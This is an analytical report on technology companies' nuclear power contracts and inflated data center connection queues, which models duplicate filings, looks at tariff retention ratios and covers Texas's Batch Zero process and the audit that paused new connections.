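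| Meta | Oklo reactors, Ohio | 1,200 | Not public | 2030, complete by 2034 | Unbuilt |
| Meta | TerraPower reactors | 690 | Not public | 2032 | Unbuilt |

Some headline figures are larger than the contracts behind them. Comanche Peak is a 2,400 MW plant (DiGangi, 2026, *Vistra supports Texas data center pause, execs say*), but Amazon's contract covers only half of that. Meta said its January 2026 agreements with Vistra, Oklo and TerraPower covered up to 6.6 GW. About a third of that comes from reactors already running, and nearly another third is an option on six more TerraPower units. That leaves about 2.3 GW of planned new supply.

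Some of the power in Google's 2,700 MW agreement with Constellation may not be nuclear. Constellation describes the agreement as support for existing assets in PJM, and the company owns gas plants as well as reactors.

The totals below are grouped by each deal's first delivery date. They include a deal's full capacity in its first year, even where deliveries grow over several years.

| First delivery | Contracted MW | New supply, MW |
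|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 4,096 | 0 |
| 2027 | 3,156 | 865 |
| 2028 | 890 | 890 |
| 2029 | 615 | 615 |
| 2030 | 1,890 | 1,890 |
| After 2030 | 1,443 | 1,443 |
| Start date not public | 3,296 | 96 |
| **Total** | **15,386** | **5,799** |

The 2030 row includes only the new capacity at Calvert Cliffs, and the existing 500 MW is in the last row. Plants that already run make up about 62% of the total, or 54% if Google's 2,700 MW agreement is excluded. Restarts account for 1,450 MW of the new supply, uprates for about 1,640 MW and unbuilt reactors for 2,710 MW.

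New supply before 2030 comes to at most 2.5 GW, enough for about two Abilene campuses, and that assumes all of Google's uprates arrive before then. Corio expects Google's restart and uprate deals to provide nearly a quarter of a national goal of 5 GW by the end of the decade. This implies that roughly 1.2 GW of the 1.6 GW Google has arranged will arrive by then, and the rest later.

### Contracts with running reactors

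The Clinton reactor will produce about as much electricity after Meta begins buying its output in 2027 as it did before. Other customers who relied on that electricity will need another source. If Meta also adds a new data center, the region will have more demand and almost no additional supply, regardless of the contract's clean-power terms.

Sellers say the contracts keep plants open. Constellation says Amazon's commitment will help it renew the licenses of the two Calvert Cliffs reactors for another 20 years. Without renewal, the reactors would close in 2034 and 2036. The argument is reasonable for a plant that needs expensive work or has lost money, but weaker where demand and prices are rising, because the owner then has good reason to keep the plant open anyway. Nobody can observe what Constellation would have done without Amazon, so the 500 MW of existing output could count as anything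 from no added supply to 500 MW of added supply after the mid-2030s.

*Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Constellation has begun to offer contracts that combine existing reactors with additional resources, such as batteries, other generation and demand response, in which customers use less power when the grid is short of it. The added resources would answer part of the objection if they are large enough. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* argues that the country also needs to restart and build reactors.

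A contract that adds no supply can still be evidence of demand, since Amazon has little reason to fix the price of 1,920 MW if it expects to use much less. But without new supply, the contract doesn't show that the grid will be able to power the computers.

### What the contracts reveal about computing

Most of these deals don't identify a computing site. Technology companies have targets for clean electricity across their whole operations, and a nuclear PPA can count toward them wherever the plant is. Microsoft said it would use Crane to match the consumption of its data centers in PJM with carbon-free power. Those data centers already run email, office software and ordinary cloud services, so the contract could go ahead even if Microsoft installed no new AI chips.

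Meta linked its 2026 agreements to its Prometheus campus in Ohio, but they can't be a power plan for that campus alone. The agreements total up to 6.6 GW, and much of the new capacity arrives in the 2030s, while Prometheus is a roughly 1 GW project that was due to start up in 2026.

A contract may also help a company win local support. Oracle is developing a large campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin. In October 2026 it agreed to subscribe to part of the output of the state's Point Beach nuclear plant, which has run since the 1970s. Oracle says it will absorb about $300 million in rising costs that would otherwise fall on other customers. The state regulator still has to approve the arrangement. The deal suggests that Oracle is serious about building in Wisconsin, but the size of the subscription need not match the size of the campus.

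Unbuilt reactors are even harder to link to planned training runs. Microsoft's Fairwater campus is due to reach full size in 2028, before any of the new reactors in the table are due to start. Oklo aims for first power from its Ohio project in 2030 (Prior, 2026, *Oklo And Meta Platforms Forge 1.2-Gigawatt Nuclear Deal*), and Kairos also aims for 2030. TerraPower's first units for Meta would follow in 2032. These dates could easily slip, given that Palisades missed its target by a year with a reactor that had already run for half a century. The contracts may support training in the 2030s, but nobody can infer the size of a particular run from them.

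### How costly the commitment is

The best argument for treating nuclear deals as a signal is their length. Microsoft's contract for Crane would last until about 2047, and Google's for Duane Arnold until about 2054. AI chips become outdated within several years, so the buyers must expect to need electricity for several generations of hardware.

These contracts also involve large sums. In the 500 MW example, the buyer would pay about $307 million a year, or $6.1 billion over 20 years. Talen expected its contract with Amazon to bring in about $18 billion.

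A buyer that no longer needs the electricity can resell it. If the contract price were $70 per MWh and the market price $50, the buyer would lose about $88 million a year, rather than the full $307 million it pays under the contract. That loss is about 0.6% of the roughly $15 billion it costs to build and equip a 500 MW AI campus. A company could therefore reasonably sign such a contract as insurance against high prices while still unsure how much computing it will build.

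Prepayments are a stronger commitment because the buyer spends money before there is any electricity to resell. Meta is prepaying Oklo, which is using the money to secure uranium fuel (Mason, 2026, *Meta Platforms Prepayment Backs Oklo's HALEU Fuel Deals*). If the reactors never run, Meta may not recover all of the money. The payment is evidence of how much Meta wants power in the 2030s, but it could use that power for advertising systems or serving AI models as well as for training.

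### Solar, wind and gas

Nuclear deals get more attention than their share of the companies' power purchases justifies. Google signed agreements for more than 22 GW of clean energy between 2010 and 2024, and Microsoft reported about 34 GW under contract in its 2025 sustainability report. These two portfolios are mostly wind and solar, and together they have more than three times the capacity of all the nuclear deals in the table, although they cover projects worldwide.

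Comparing megawatts of capacity overstates the difference, because wind and solar farms run below full output much of the time. If the 56 GW runs at an average of 30% of capacity, it supplies about 17 GW on average. The nuclear deals would supply about 14 GW at 90%, once every reactor and uprate is running. The same adjustment applies to individual contracts. *Meta Announces PPA With RWE for 298-MW Texas Solar Power Project* (Proctor, 2026) reported that Meta agreed in 2026 to buy the output of a 298 MW solar farm in North Texas. At 25% of capacity, the farm would average about 75 MW, so matching Amazon's share of Comanche Peak would take 14 or 15 such farms.

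Gas power is easier to overlook than nuclear power because technology companies often sign no PPA for it. Instead, a utility builds the plant and recovers the cost through the customer's electric service agreement. In August 2025, Louisiana regulators approved three gas plants, totaling about 2.3 GW, that the utility Entergy proposed mainly to serve Meta's Hyperion campus and planned to finish in 2028 and 2029. Meta's contracts are due to add only 30 MW of new nuclear capacity by the end of 2029, from the uprate at Clinton. The gas plants are also much better evidence of planned computing because Entergy sized and scheduled them for a particular campus.

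## Grid connection requests and why they multiply

A connection request commits the applicant to almost nothing, unlike a nuclear contract, which commits the buyer to years of payments. In June 2026 the Texas load queue reached 474 GW, more than five times the state's record peak demand and nearly 400 times the power of the Abilene campus. Most of that load will probably never appear. Applicants often have good reason to file several requests for one campus, which can explain much of the excess without fraud or foolishness.

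### Why a developer files more than once

Suppose a developer wants one 500 MW campus and doesn't much mind where it goes. Another request is worth filing as long as:

*chance that this request is the one that matters × value of a site with power > cost of filing*

The chance that an extra request makes a difference is smaller than the site's own chance of success, because a request at a fifth site only matters if the other four fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 20% chance of winning power, independent of the others, and that a site with power is worth $50 million to the developer. The first request is then worth $10 million. The second matters only in the 80% of cases where the first fails, so it is worth $8 million, the third is worth $6.4 million, and so on. If a filing costs $4 million, including the fee, a land option and engineering work, the developer stops after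 the fifth, which is worth about $4.1 million.

The table shows what happens at lower costs when ten such developers each want one campus.

| Cost of one filing | Requests per developer | Chance of winning at least one site | Combined queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 5 | 67% | 25 GW |
| $1 million | 11 | 91% | 55 GW |
| $100,000 | 21 | 99% | 105 GW |

The ten developers want a total of 5 GW in every row. In the top row they request 25 GW, but only about two-thirds of them win a site, so the expected load is 3.4 GW. If three of the ten lack the money to build, the expected load falls to about 2.4 GW, less than a tenth of the 25 GW requested.

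The bottom row uses Texas's flat study fee. Filing a request also takes staff time and some claim to the land, so few developers would file as many as 21. But the fee is only 0.0007% of the cost of building and equipping the campus, so by itself it does very little to deter extra requests.

Crowding can make the problem worse by leading developers to file more requests, but only where filing is cheap. If a longer queue cuts each site's chance of success to 10%, a developer who pays $1 million per filing goes from 11 requests to 16, because the earlier requests are more likely to fail and another backup is worth more. At $4 million per filing, the same change cuts the number from five to three.

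The model also leaves out time, which may matter as much as the chance of success. Jason Carolan, an executive at the data center developer Flexential, told Latitude Media that the company could once get power almost anywhere in the country within a year. It now sells space two or three years in advance and asks utilities for their plans five to seven years out. It often talks to several utilities at once to see which request will be met first. Even a developer certain to get power at one site has a reason to request it at a second that might be ready a year sooner.

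Developers also file connection requests to get a quote. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) explains that a developer usually decides whether to sign an electric service agreement only after learning what the new substation equipment will cost and when it will be ready. The report quotes a former Texas utility commissioner, who said that applicants will "buy queue positions all day long" while a position costs less than the option to use it is worth. The Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned the report and would probably welcome evidence that utilities plan too many gas plants. Its sponsorship may have influenced which industry quotes the report includes, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on who paid for it.

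### The same project in several places

Duplicate filing is the most widely reported way a queue can overstate demand. A senior manager at PJM told a legal conference that companies "are pitching the same data centers in different locations," according to London Economics International. Environmental groups told FERC that PJM cannot check whether a campus proposed in one utility's territory has also been proposed in another's, so its forecast could count the same campus twice. The Berkeley energy economist Severin Borenstein said in August 2026 that developers routinely file in several territories without intending to build everything (Broadband Breakfast, *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated*, 2026).

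Peter Freed, Meta's former director of energy strategy, said that several sellers offer technology companies the same project, and that the companies take a while to notice. A vice president of the pipeline company Williams reported similar double and triple counting in gas supply, because different companies were each developing a piece of one project.

These accounts are all testimony, and none includes a count of duplicate requests. A former Google engineering director estimated that there were five to ten times more connection requests than data centers under construction, but that gap would include failed and speculative projects as well as duplicates. The accounts also overlap, since London Economics International took Freed's remark from Latitude Media. Flexential described talks with several power providers, but those talks may not have led to several formal requests. Duplicate filing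 is probably common, but this evidence doesn't show whether it accounts for a fifth of the queue or four-fifths.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires customers to disclose similar connection requests, which makes Texas the most promising place to look for a count of such requests. However, customers must disclose another request only if its approval would lead them to change, delay or withdraw this one. An earlier draft from the Texas Legislature (2025) covered requests "inside or outside this state", but the final law covers only those in Texas, so a developer choosing between Dallas and Ohio need not disclose the Ohio request.

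The customer can also withhold or anonymize sensitive details, and the utility may share the information only with the state commission and ERCOT. Under the commission's proposed rule, as Mondaq described it, customers would disclose similar requests when they reached an intermediate agreement with the utility, but many projects in the queue have not reached one. AEP Texas, a large utility in the state, also requires customers to disclose overlapping projects, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. Little of this information is public. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) breaks the queue down by size, utility, date, region and type of project, but has no category for duplicates.

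### Sites without tenants

Some applicants have land and a plausible grid connection but no customer to use the computers. They may hope to sell the site once it has power. In the model above, a developer who wants one campus gains less from each extra request, which limits how many it files. An applicant who can sell every successful site gains $10 million from each one, so it keeps filing until it runs out of land, money or buyers.

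A member of the Pennsylvania governor's office said that only 20 of more than 100 data centers proposed in the state had applied for the permits they needed to move forward, and that most had secured neither a power source nor a customer. Reuters reported this in *Texas’ halt on powering data centers reflects US reckoning over ‘ghost’ demand*, a September 2026 review of requests across the country. The review also describes landowners rushing to profit from sites with access to power.

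A project without a tenant may still be real, since a good site may well attract one later. Whether it does depends on how much computing AI companies turn out to want. Connection requests for such projects are bets on future AI demand, so using them as evidence of that demand is circular.

### Padding and early start dates

A developer may also request 500 MW while planning to build only 300 MW at first, because asking for more later could mean another wait. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. London Economics International found minimum bills set at 50–85% of contracted capacity in several places. Utilities use these minimums to discourage customers from requesting more than they need. At 50%, a customer with a 500 MW contract could leave 250 MW unused without paying a minimum charge on it. Some utilities also penalize customers who exceed their contracted capacity, which gives even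 honest customers a reason to request a little more than they expect to need.

The sizes of the Texas requests are consistent with padding. In *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a July presentation to state senators by ERCOT's chief executive, the 150 projects with the most complete earlier studies averaged about 430 MW, while the 315 with no qualifying study averaged about 870 MW. This difference could also reflect a real shift toward larger campuses, and construction records confirm that the largest sites are growing. Outsiders can't separate the two explanations without knowing what each applicant plans to build.

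Requested start dates can also mislead about when the load will arrive, though they don't change the total. In October 2025 the Texas queue was just over 200 GW, and most projects aimed to start by the second quarter of 2028, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*. If those projects made up half the capacity and opened at full size, Texas would need to serve about 100 GW of new load in under three years, more than its record peak demand.

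Many applicants presumably gave a date for only the first building, so the dates are less absurd than that calculation suggests. They are still very hard to reconcile with the pace of connections. ERCOT's stability assessment, a late check before a site receives power, covered only 3.9 GW of large loads due to energize in the last quarter of 2026. Any explanation for the recorded early dates is a guess. Some applicants may want to impress tenants, and others may not have heard from the utility how long the connection will take.

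### How the Texas queue grew

The earliest count below is from lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial compilation of ERCOT's reports. The 2023 count is from Reuters, the next two are from the Texas Tribune (2025), and the last three are from ERCOT.

| Date | Texas load queue |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | 38 GW |
| 2023 | About 48 GW |
| September 2024 | 56 GW |
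| October 2025 | 205 GW |
| End of 2025 | About 232 GW |
| March 2026 | 410 GW |
| June 2026 | 474 GW |

Vegas gives the 474 GW as a June count, though news reports often date it to August, when Governor Abbott cited it in ordering the state's audit. About 90% of the 474 GW is for data centers.

The queue grew about 8.5-fold between September 2024 and June 2026. Over the same 21 months, the power of the largest AI site would have grown about 4.3-fold if it doubled every ten months. The queue is therefore a poor guide to how fast the largest AI campuses are growing. The difference doesn't prove that the extra requests have no real projects behind them, because plans can grow faster than construction for a while if companies expect to build much more later.

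A sudden jump in requests can be misleading, as the first quarter of 2026 shows. *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (Billo, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's vice president in charge of connections, reports that ERCOT received 198 new requests that quarter and its queue rose by 178 GW. ERCOT was about to change how it studied large loads, which gave developers a reason to file before the new rules took effect. By mid-March, ERCOT had received 137 of these requests, totaling about 140 GW, but had not yet processed them.

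RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributed the queue's new record to many requests submitted by Oncor, which runs power lines in the Dallas area and elsewhere in Texas. Developers could have approached Oncor well before it submitted their requests to ERCOT, so the jump shows when the requests entered ERCOT's records, but perhaps little about when companies decided they needed more computing.

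### What the 445.8 GW consisted of

ERCOT (2026) published a useful breakdown in its April monthly report, when applications totaled 445.8 GW by 2033.

| Status | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No study submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Running | 5.9 | 1.3% |

For many of the requests that make up the 321 GW, ERCOT knew only the megawatts, the timing and a rough location, and some had no confirmed connection point, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. Billo told ERCOT's board that some requests might be speculative, but others might be stuck in utilities' backlogs or still awaiting study.

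The "No Studies Submitted" category also includes capacity that engineers have already studied. If ERCOT reviews a 500 MW campus and can approve only 300 MW, it moves the other 200 MW into this category until someone finds a way to connect it or the customer cancels. A serious developer on a weak part of the grid can therefore add capacity to the category that looks most speculative.

By late July, projects without a qualifying study accounted for 274 GW out of about 498 GW, or 55%. This category differs slightly from the one used in April. Part of the improvement may be finished paperwork, because developers had faced a July 10 deadline to get their studies reviewed. The July count included 688 projects, far fewer than the 1,800 in press reports about the audit. The reason for the gap is unclear, but the larger number may count phases or connection points of one project separately.

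ERCOT calculates the 5.9 GW of running load by adding up the highest demand it has ever observed at each site, even if those peaks happened months apart. The sum can therefore overstate how much the sites draw at once. ERCOT reported in its March 2026 status update that approved large loads drew at most 3.8 GW at any one moment in the month, although the slide labels that month March 2025, perhaps by mistake. The 5.9 GW also includes cryptocurrency mines, so the AI portion must be smaller.

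### Why 1.3% is not a realization rate

The running load is 1.3% of the whole queue. The lli-radar site does a similar calculation with slightly older figures and presents the result, 0.9%, as the share of requests that become reality. That would be correct only if all the requested load were due to be running by now.

Most of the load in the April total is not due to be running yet. The total covers load planned through 2033, and nearly nine-tenths of it joined the queue after September 2024. London Economics International reports that a data center usually takes two to three years to design, permit and build, so this calculation would count even a genuine project from early 2026 as a failure.

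New requests also lower the ratio even when no campus starts or stops running. Without the 140 GW of submissions that ERCOT was processing in March, the April ratio would be 1.9% instead of 1.3%.

A proper calculation would find what share of the megawatts due to be running by, say, April 2026 were running by then, but the public totals don't track individual projects from request to operation. Dividing the 5.9 GW by the 48 GW in the queue in 2023 gives about 12%, and at least allows time for construction. This figure is still crude, because some of the 2023 requests had later start dates and may yet succeed, and some of the sites now running may have applied after 2023 or been in operation before it.

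Another possible comparison uses only projects with approval to energize. In April, 9.1 GW had that approval, and 5.9 GW of it (65%) had appeared as load. This share is a better guide to how quickly sites use their approved capacity than to whether new requests will succeed, because both numbers exclude projects that failed before approval.

### Georgia, Great Britain and the 700 GW count

Georgia Power, the state's largest utility, has reported a pipeline of over 68 GW, of which more than 60 GW lacks binding commitments. That leaves roughly 8 GW, or 12%, with some contractual backing. In the Texas breakdown, about 7% had at least met ERCOT's requirements. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a binding commitment means that a customer has accepted obligations, whereas ERCOT's stages mostly track engineering and approval.

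In 2024 Microsoft, a major power customer, urged Georgia's regulators to base near-term decisions primarily on "known, mature projects that have made firm commitments to Georgia Power," according to London Economics International. Microsoft argued that overestimating data center demand could lead the utility to buy too much carbon-intensive power. The company builds data centers, so it would seem to have little reason to understate their demand, though it had its own climate targets and electricity bills to consider.

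Great Britain has had a similar surge. Ofgem, the energy regulator, reported that contracted connection offers for new demand grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. It counted about 140 data center projects totaling 50 GW, more than the country's recent peak demand of about 45 GW. Unlike many applicants in Texas, these applicants had contracts for their connections. The total still tripled in seven months, which suggests that having to sign a contract did little to deter them. A request's firmness depends on how much the customer would lose by withdrawing, so a "contracted" megawatt in Britain is not necessarily firmer than a "requested" one in the United States.

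Reuters produced the widest US count of grid connection requests. It added the 474 GW in Texas to about 270 GW at ten large utilities in the Midwest, the mid-Atlantic and the South, for a total of over 700 GW. This is more than ten times industry estimates of what all US data centers now use.

The Reuters total is a better measure of how much paperwork utilities face than of demand. Utilities have no common standard for reporting requests. Some disclose only projects with signed contracts, while others include inquiries from companies that have made no commitment. Adding regions together can also count one project several times. A developer who wants one 500 MW campus and applies in Texas, Ohio and Georgia could add 1,500 MW to the total. Because Georgia Power's parent, Southern Company, is among the ten utilities, adding Georgia's 68 GW to the Reuters figure could count the same requests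 again.

### What generator queues suggest

No large group of AI data center requests is old enough to have a complete record, but power plants have gone through connection queues for decades. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that about 19% of the US power plant projects that applied between 2000 and 2018 were operating by the end of 2023. Those projects made up only 14% of the requested capacity, so larger projects were evidently less likely to be completed. Like data center developers, plant developers had reason to file early and submit many requests, because they could learn the cost of a connection from the study and then withdraw.

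Early figures for data centers and other large customers show many withdrawals as well. GridUnity, a software supplier to one of the largest US utilities, told Latitude Media that customers had already canceled nearly 30% of the applications they submitted to that utility in 2024. A public database showed 162 withdrawals among 521 load requests, or 31%, but it covers only a few areas, and many withdrawn projects have disappeared from the public record. Both shares would probably rise as the remaining requests get older.

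The 14% completion rate may not apply to data centers. A wind developer needs a windy site, but a data center can go almost anywhere with power, land and fiber, so duplicate requests may be more common and the completion rate lower. Large technology companies can also pay for grid upgrades that would be too expensive for a small solar project, which should raise the rate. Whether a data center gets built also depends on demand for computing, which could change quickly. Borenstein pointed to the late 1990s, when forecasts of the internet's electricity use were far too high. Usage rose twentyfold, but electricity consumption less than doubled because computers became much more efficient.

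Applying 14% to the Texas queue anyway gives about 66 GW, more than 11 times the large load that had operated there by April. Connecting that much at the 3.9 GW per quarter expected for late 2026 would take more than four years. Borenstein likewise argued that although the queues overstate near-term demand, there isn't enough equipment available to serve it. Even a heavily inflated queue can contain more real projects than the grid can connect on time.

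## What happens to the queues when a request costs money

Developers file extra requests partly because filing is cheap. If the price goes up, the requests that remain should be the ones developers value most. Since 2025, two Midwestern utilities and the state of Texas have made it more expensive or more difficult to request power, so it is possible to compare totals before and after:

*retention ratio = megawatts remaining after the change ÷ megawatts before it*

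The retention ratio can be low even when developers haven't cut their plans. If a developer files five requests for one campus and later withdraws four, the ratio is 20%, but the developer still plans to build the whole campus.

### Why it matters when the money is due

Utilities mostly charge for requests through a large-load tariff, a set of rules for very large customers. A typical tariff requires a study fee near the start and a deposit or other proof of finance. It also sets a minimum monthly bill and a fee for leaving early, which apply only to customers who sign a contract.

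The model from the previous section shows how much the timing matters. Ten developers each want one 500 MW campus, each site has a 20% chance of winning power, a site with power is worth $50 million, and each filing costs $1 million. Suppose the utility adds a charge of $25 million per site, or $50,000 per megawatt. If the charge is a refundable deposit, it costs the developer only the interest, about $2 million for a year at 8%.

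| Form of the $25 million charge | Requests per developer | Combined queue |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 11 | 55 GW |
| Refundable deposit, held for one year | 6 | 30 GW |
| Nonrefundable fee, due once a site wins power | 8 | 40 GW |
| Nonrefundable fee, due with the request | 0 | 0 GW |

In the bottom row, the fee keeps out everyone, including developers who would have built, because $26 million is too much to pay for a one-in-five chance at $50 million. Real utilities avoid this by keeping early fees small.

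When the fee is due only after a developer wins power for a site, developers still file eight requests each. About eight of the ten developers then win power for at least one site, pay the fee for one and drop the rest. The queue falls from 40 GW to about 4 GW, a retention ratio of 10%, even though most developers go ahead with the campus they wanted.

Texas is closest to this case because developers there learn how much capacity they will receive before they post security. Its queue may therefore not shrink much until ERCOT announces those amounts.

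### AEP Ohio

Ohio's regulators approved a data center tariff for the utility AEP Ohio in 2025. It requires developers to show that they are financially viable, pay nonrefundable study fees, and pay exit fees if they don't meet their contracts. According to RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*, data centers had requested 30 GW before the tariff, nearly three times the utility's typical peak demand of 10.5 GW. Under the tariff, customers signed new contracts for only 5.6 GW.

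Another 12.2 GW was already under contract, so AEP Ohio now has 17.8 GW of contracted data center projects due to come online through 2035. RMI, a nonprofit that promotes clean energy, doesn't specify whether the original 30 GW included those earlier contracts. The retention ratio depends on whether it did, and on what is counted as remaining.

| Comparison | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
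| All requests with new contracts | 30 GW | 5.6 GW | 19% |
| Requests that had no contract with new contracts, if the 30 GW included the earlier 12.2 GW | 17.8 GW | 5.6 GW | 31% |
| All requests with all contracts, on the same assumption | 30 GW | 17.8 GW | 59% |
| Forecast of 2030 demand, before and after the tariff | About 11.4 GW | 7.6 GW | About 67% |

The 59% is a poor measure of the tariff's effect because customers signed more than two-thirds of those contracts before the tariff existed. A range of 19–31% is more reasonable for new contracts. However, signing a contract is a stricter test than staying in the queue. A developer may have paid for a study and still be negotiating, so more than 5.6 GW of requests could have remained in the queue after the new fees took effect.

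The forecast fell by only a third, much less than the requests, because AEP Ohio's earlier forecast had already left out most of the 30 GW and the tariff had less speculative load to remove. The new forecast of 7.6 GW presumably covers only new large customers, since it is below the utility's existing peak, although RMI describes it as system-wide demand. It is less than half of the 17.8 GW under contract, partly because some of those projects will open after 2030.

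We would expect a figure close to 19% if every applicant had filed five times for one campus and then signed one contract, or if every applicant had filed once and four out of five had given up. AI companies' plans would be intact in the first case and much smaller in the second. We can't tell the two cases apart from the AEP Ohio totals, because they give megawatts without identifying the projects.

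### Indiana Michigan Power

Indiana Michigan Power, which has the same parent company as AEP Ohio, adopted a large-load tariff through a settlement in 2025. The tariff requires customers to make long-term financial commitments and to get the state commission's approval before reducing their contracted capacity. RMI reports that the utility's forecast for 2030 then fell by about half, to 3.2 GW.

The approval rule is meant to discourage inflated requests. A developer that contracts for 500 MW and later needs only 300 MW can't simply give up the difference, so it has good reason to request a realistic amount. Some of the 3.2 GW reduction may therefore come from smaller requests for the same campuses.

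Delays can also lower the forecast for a single year. If a 500 MW campus moves its opening from 2030 to 2032, it drops out of the 2030 forecast without being canceled. RMI credits the tariff with screening out speculative projects. The timing fits, but without a similar utility that kept its old rules to compare against, it is hard to know how much of the fall would have happened anyway. The 50% figure is better evidence of how much load Indiana Michigan Power should prepare for than of how much computing its customers want.

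### Texas after Senate Bill 6

The Texas queue grew from 205 GW to 474 GW between October 2025 and June 2026. Comparing its size before and after Senate Bill 6, the 2025 law on large customers, therefore gives a "retention ratio" of 230%, which cannot be the share of requests that stayed.

The law was slow to affect what developers paid, because the state commission did not adopt the rule containing the $100,000 study fee until September 2026. Developers who expected stricter procedures had reason to file before they took effect. A large and growing queue in the year after the law passed is therefore weak evidence that the requests could meet its requirements.

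Batch Zero was the first statewide screen to sort existing requests. Projects had to meet criteria for study maturity and commitment to enter it, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). The state commission approved the process on June 18, 2026. Developers had to give their utilities the required studies and sworn statements in July, and the utilities had until July 24 to send them to ERCOT.

Projects that are already running, or that have completed studies and bought equipment, count as base load and generally keep their earlier capacity, according to Mondaq's *ERCOT's Proposed Batch Zero Process*. Less prepared projects enter as studied load or wait for a later batch as excluded load. When the commission approved the process, ERCOT (2026) announced that applications for the next batch, Batch 1, were expected to open in summer 2027.

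Oncor's figures come closest to a before-and-after comparison. *Oncor weighs impact of Texas data center freeze* (Penrod, 2026) put the utility's pipeline at nearly 300 GW in August. Oncor's parent company, Sempra, linked about 44 GW of large-load requests to Batch Zero in its second-quarter results. That is about 15% of the pipeline.

The 15% is close to AEP Ohio's 19%, but it measures something different. To enter Batch Zero, Oncor's customers needed to have done enough engineering work by July, but they didn't have to sign a contract with an exit fee. A serious developer who applied in spring 2026 may not have had time to finish that work. Oncor's pipeline may also include early inquiries that never reached ERCOT's queue. The 44 GW is therefore a better indicator of which projects were ready than of which ones have a future tenant.

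*CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection* (Walton, 2026) reports that CenterPoint, the utility that serves the Houston area, expected about 14 GW of its requests to be eligible for Batch Zero. CenterPoint also expected its total load to grow by 50% by the end of 2029, largely because of data centers in that process. A utility can exclude many requests and still have to prepare for rapid growth.

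### The pause and the conditional classifications

Governor Greg Abbott ordered the audit that paused new data center connections on August 3, 2026, four days before ERCOT was due to classify the projects. Patel (2026) reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that projects could lose access to the grid if they fail to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effect on local communities.

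ERCOT missed its August 7 deadline, and on August 20 the state commission gave it more time. The commission also approved ERCOT's request to include projects in its quarterly stability assessments once it had conditionally classified them as base load, so some of the engineering could continue.

On September 3, ERCOT sent utilities its conditional classifications. According to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026), a project may still have to pass verification, correct the computer model of how its equipment behaves during grid disturbances, or obtain an exception from the commission. A project that fails any of its conditions could lose its place in the batch. ERCOT also declined to seek some exceptions that developers requested.

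The classification affects developers' place in the queue, how many megawatts they receive, the security they must post and when capacity becomes available. Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026), a law firm's notice to clients, warned that developers had only three business days to dispute a reclassification.

This process can produce useful public information, as when Core Scientific, a company expanding into AI data centers, disclosed its conditional status in a securities filing. The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Gets Conditional ERCOT Status for 1 GW at Texas Sites* reports that 300 MW of existing capacity at the company's Pecos site received conditional base-load status. The final power allocation and ramp schedule for Pecos must wait until Batch Zero ends. Someone who read only the headline could easily mistake the conditional status for 1 GW of assured power.

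### What verification will test

During verification, developers answer detailed questions about whether they meet the criteria for their class, and a person with authority to bind the company must swear to the answers. A rich speculator can pay a fee as easily as a serious developer can, but swearing that work is complete is much easier for a developer who has done it.

ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page still listed verification as a step before final classification at the start of December 2026. ERCOT plans to publish two reports on December 10, according to the financial news service Octus. One will confirm which projects qualify for Batch Zero, and the other will cover data centers' effects on local communities. The state commission is due to discuss them at a public meeting on December 17.

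The first report could provide the best Texas test so far, especially if it gives megawatts for each class and the reasons projects failed. ERCOT's notice of the conditional classifications didn't include those megawatt totals. The reasons matter because a developer's failure to prove control of the land is evidence of speculation, while a project that fails because of an error in a stability model may still be serious and need another month of engineering.

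Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026) reported that about 300 data centers of 75 MW or more were in the Batch Zero process. If they average about 430 MW, like the best-studied projects in ERCOT's July figures, they total roughly 130 GW, or 27% of the 474 GW queue. This estimate is rough because the true average could be quite different and ERCOT may yet exclude some of the 300.

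The audit also covers data centers and cryptocurrency mines too small for Batch Zero, down to 25 MW. In April, ERCOT knew of 157 medium-sized facilities with a combined capacity of almost 8.8 GW. That is more than the 5.9 GW of large load that had appeared on the Texas grid by then, so counting only sites of 75 MW and above can miss a substantial amount of planned computing. But these sites average only 56 MW, which makes them poor candidates for the largest training runs.

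### How much the pause could delay

The pause affects some projects that have already passed almost every test. In August, ERCOT had 17 large loads, mostly data centers, that had completed stability assessments and were due to come online later in the year. Utility Dive reported that they needed only ERCOT's approval to energize. Their combined peak demand would be about 6.6 GW, but they would take about five years to reach it. At a steady rate, they would add about 1.3 GW a year, roughly the demand of one Abilene campus.

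The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That load is about a fifth of the national pipeline, according to *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (Walton, 2026). The national pipeline would then be roughly 250 GW, little more than half the size of the Texas queue alone, so BloombergNEF evidently counts far fewer projects than ERCOT does.

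The $15 billion is about $300 million per gigawatt, or $150 million for a 500 MW campus. That is 1% of the cost of building and equipping the campus, but six times the $25 million charge in the model above. So a developer with a good site in another state may leave Texas because of the delay, even if it would have stayed and paid the new fees.

The delay will also last beyond December. ERCOT has acknowledged that it will miss the April 9, 2027 deadline for Batch Zero's study results, and it hasn't set a new one. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies told clients that the 2027 session of the Texas legislature could cause further delay.

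### The 41 GW at AEP Texas

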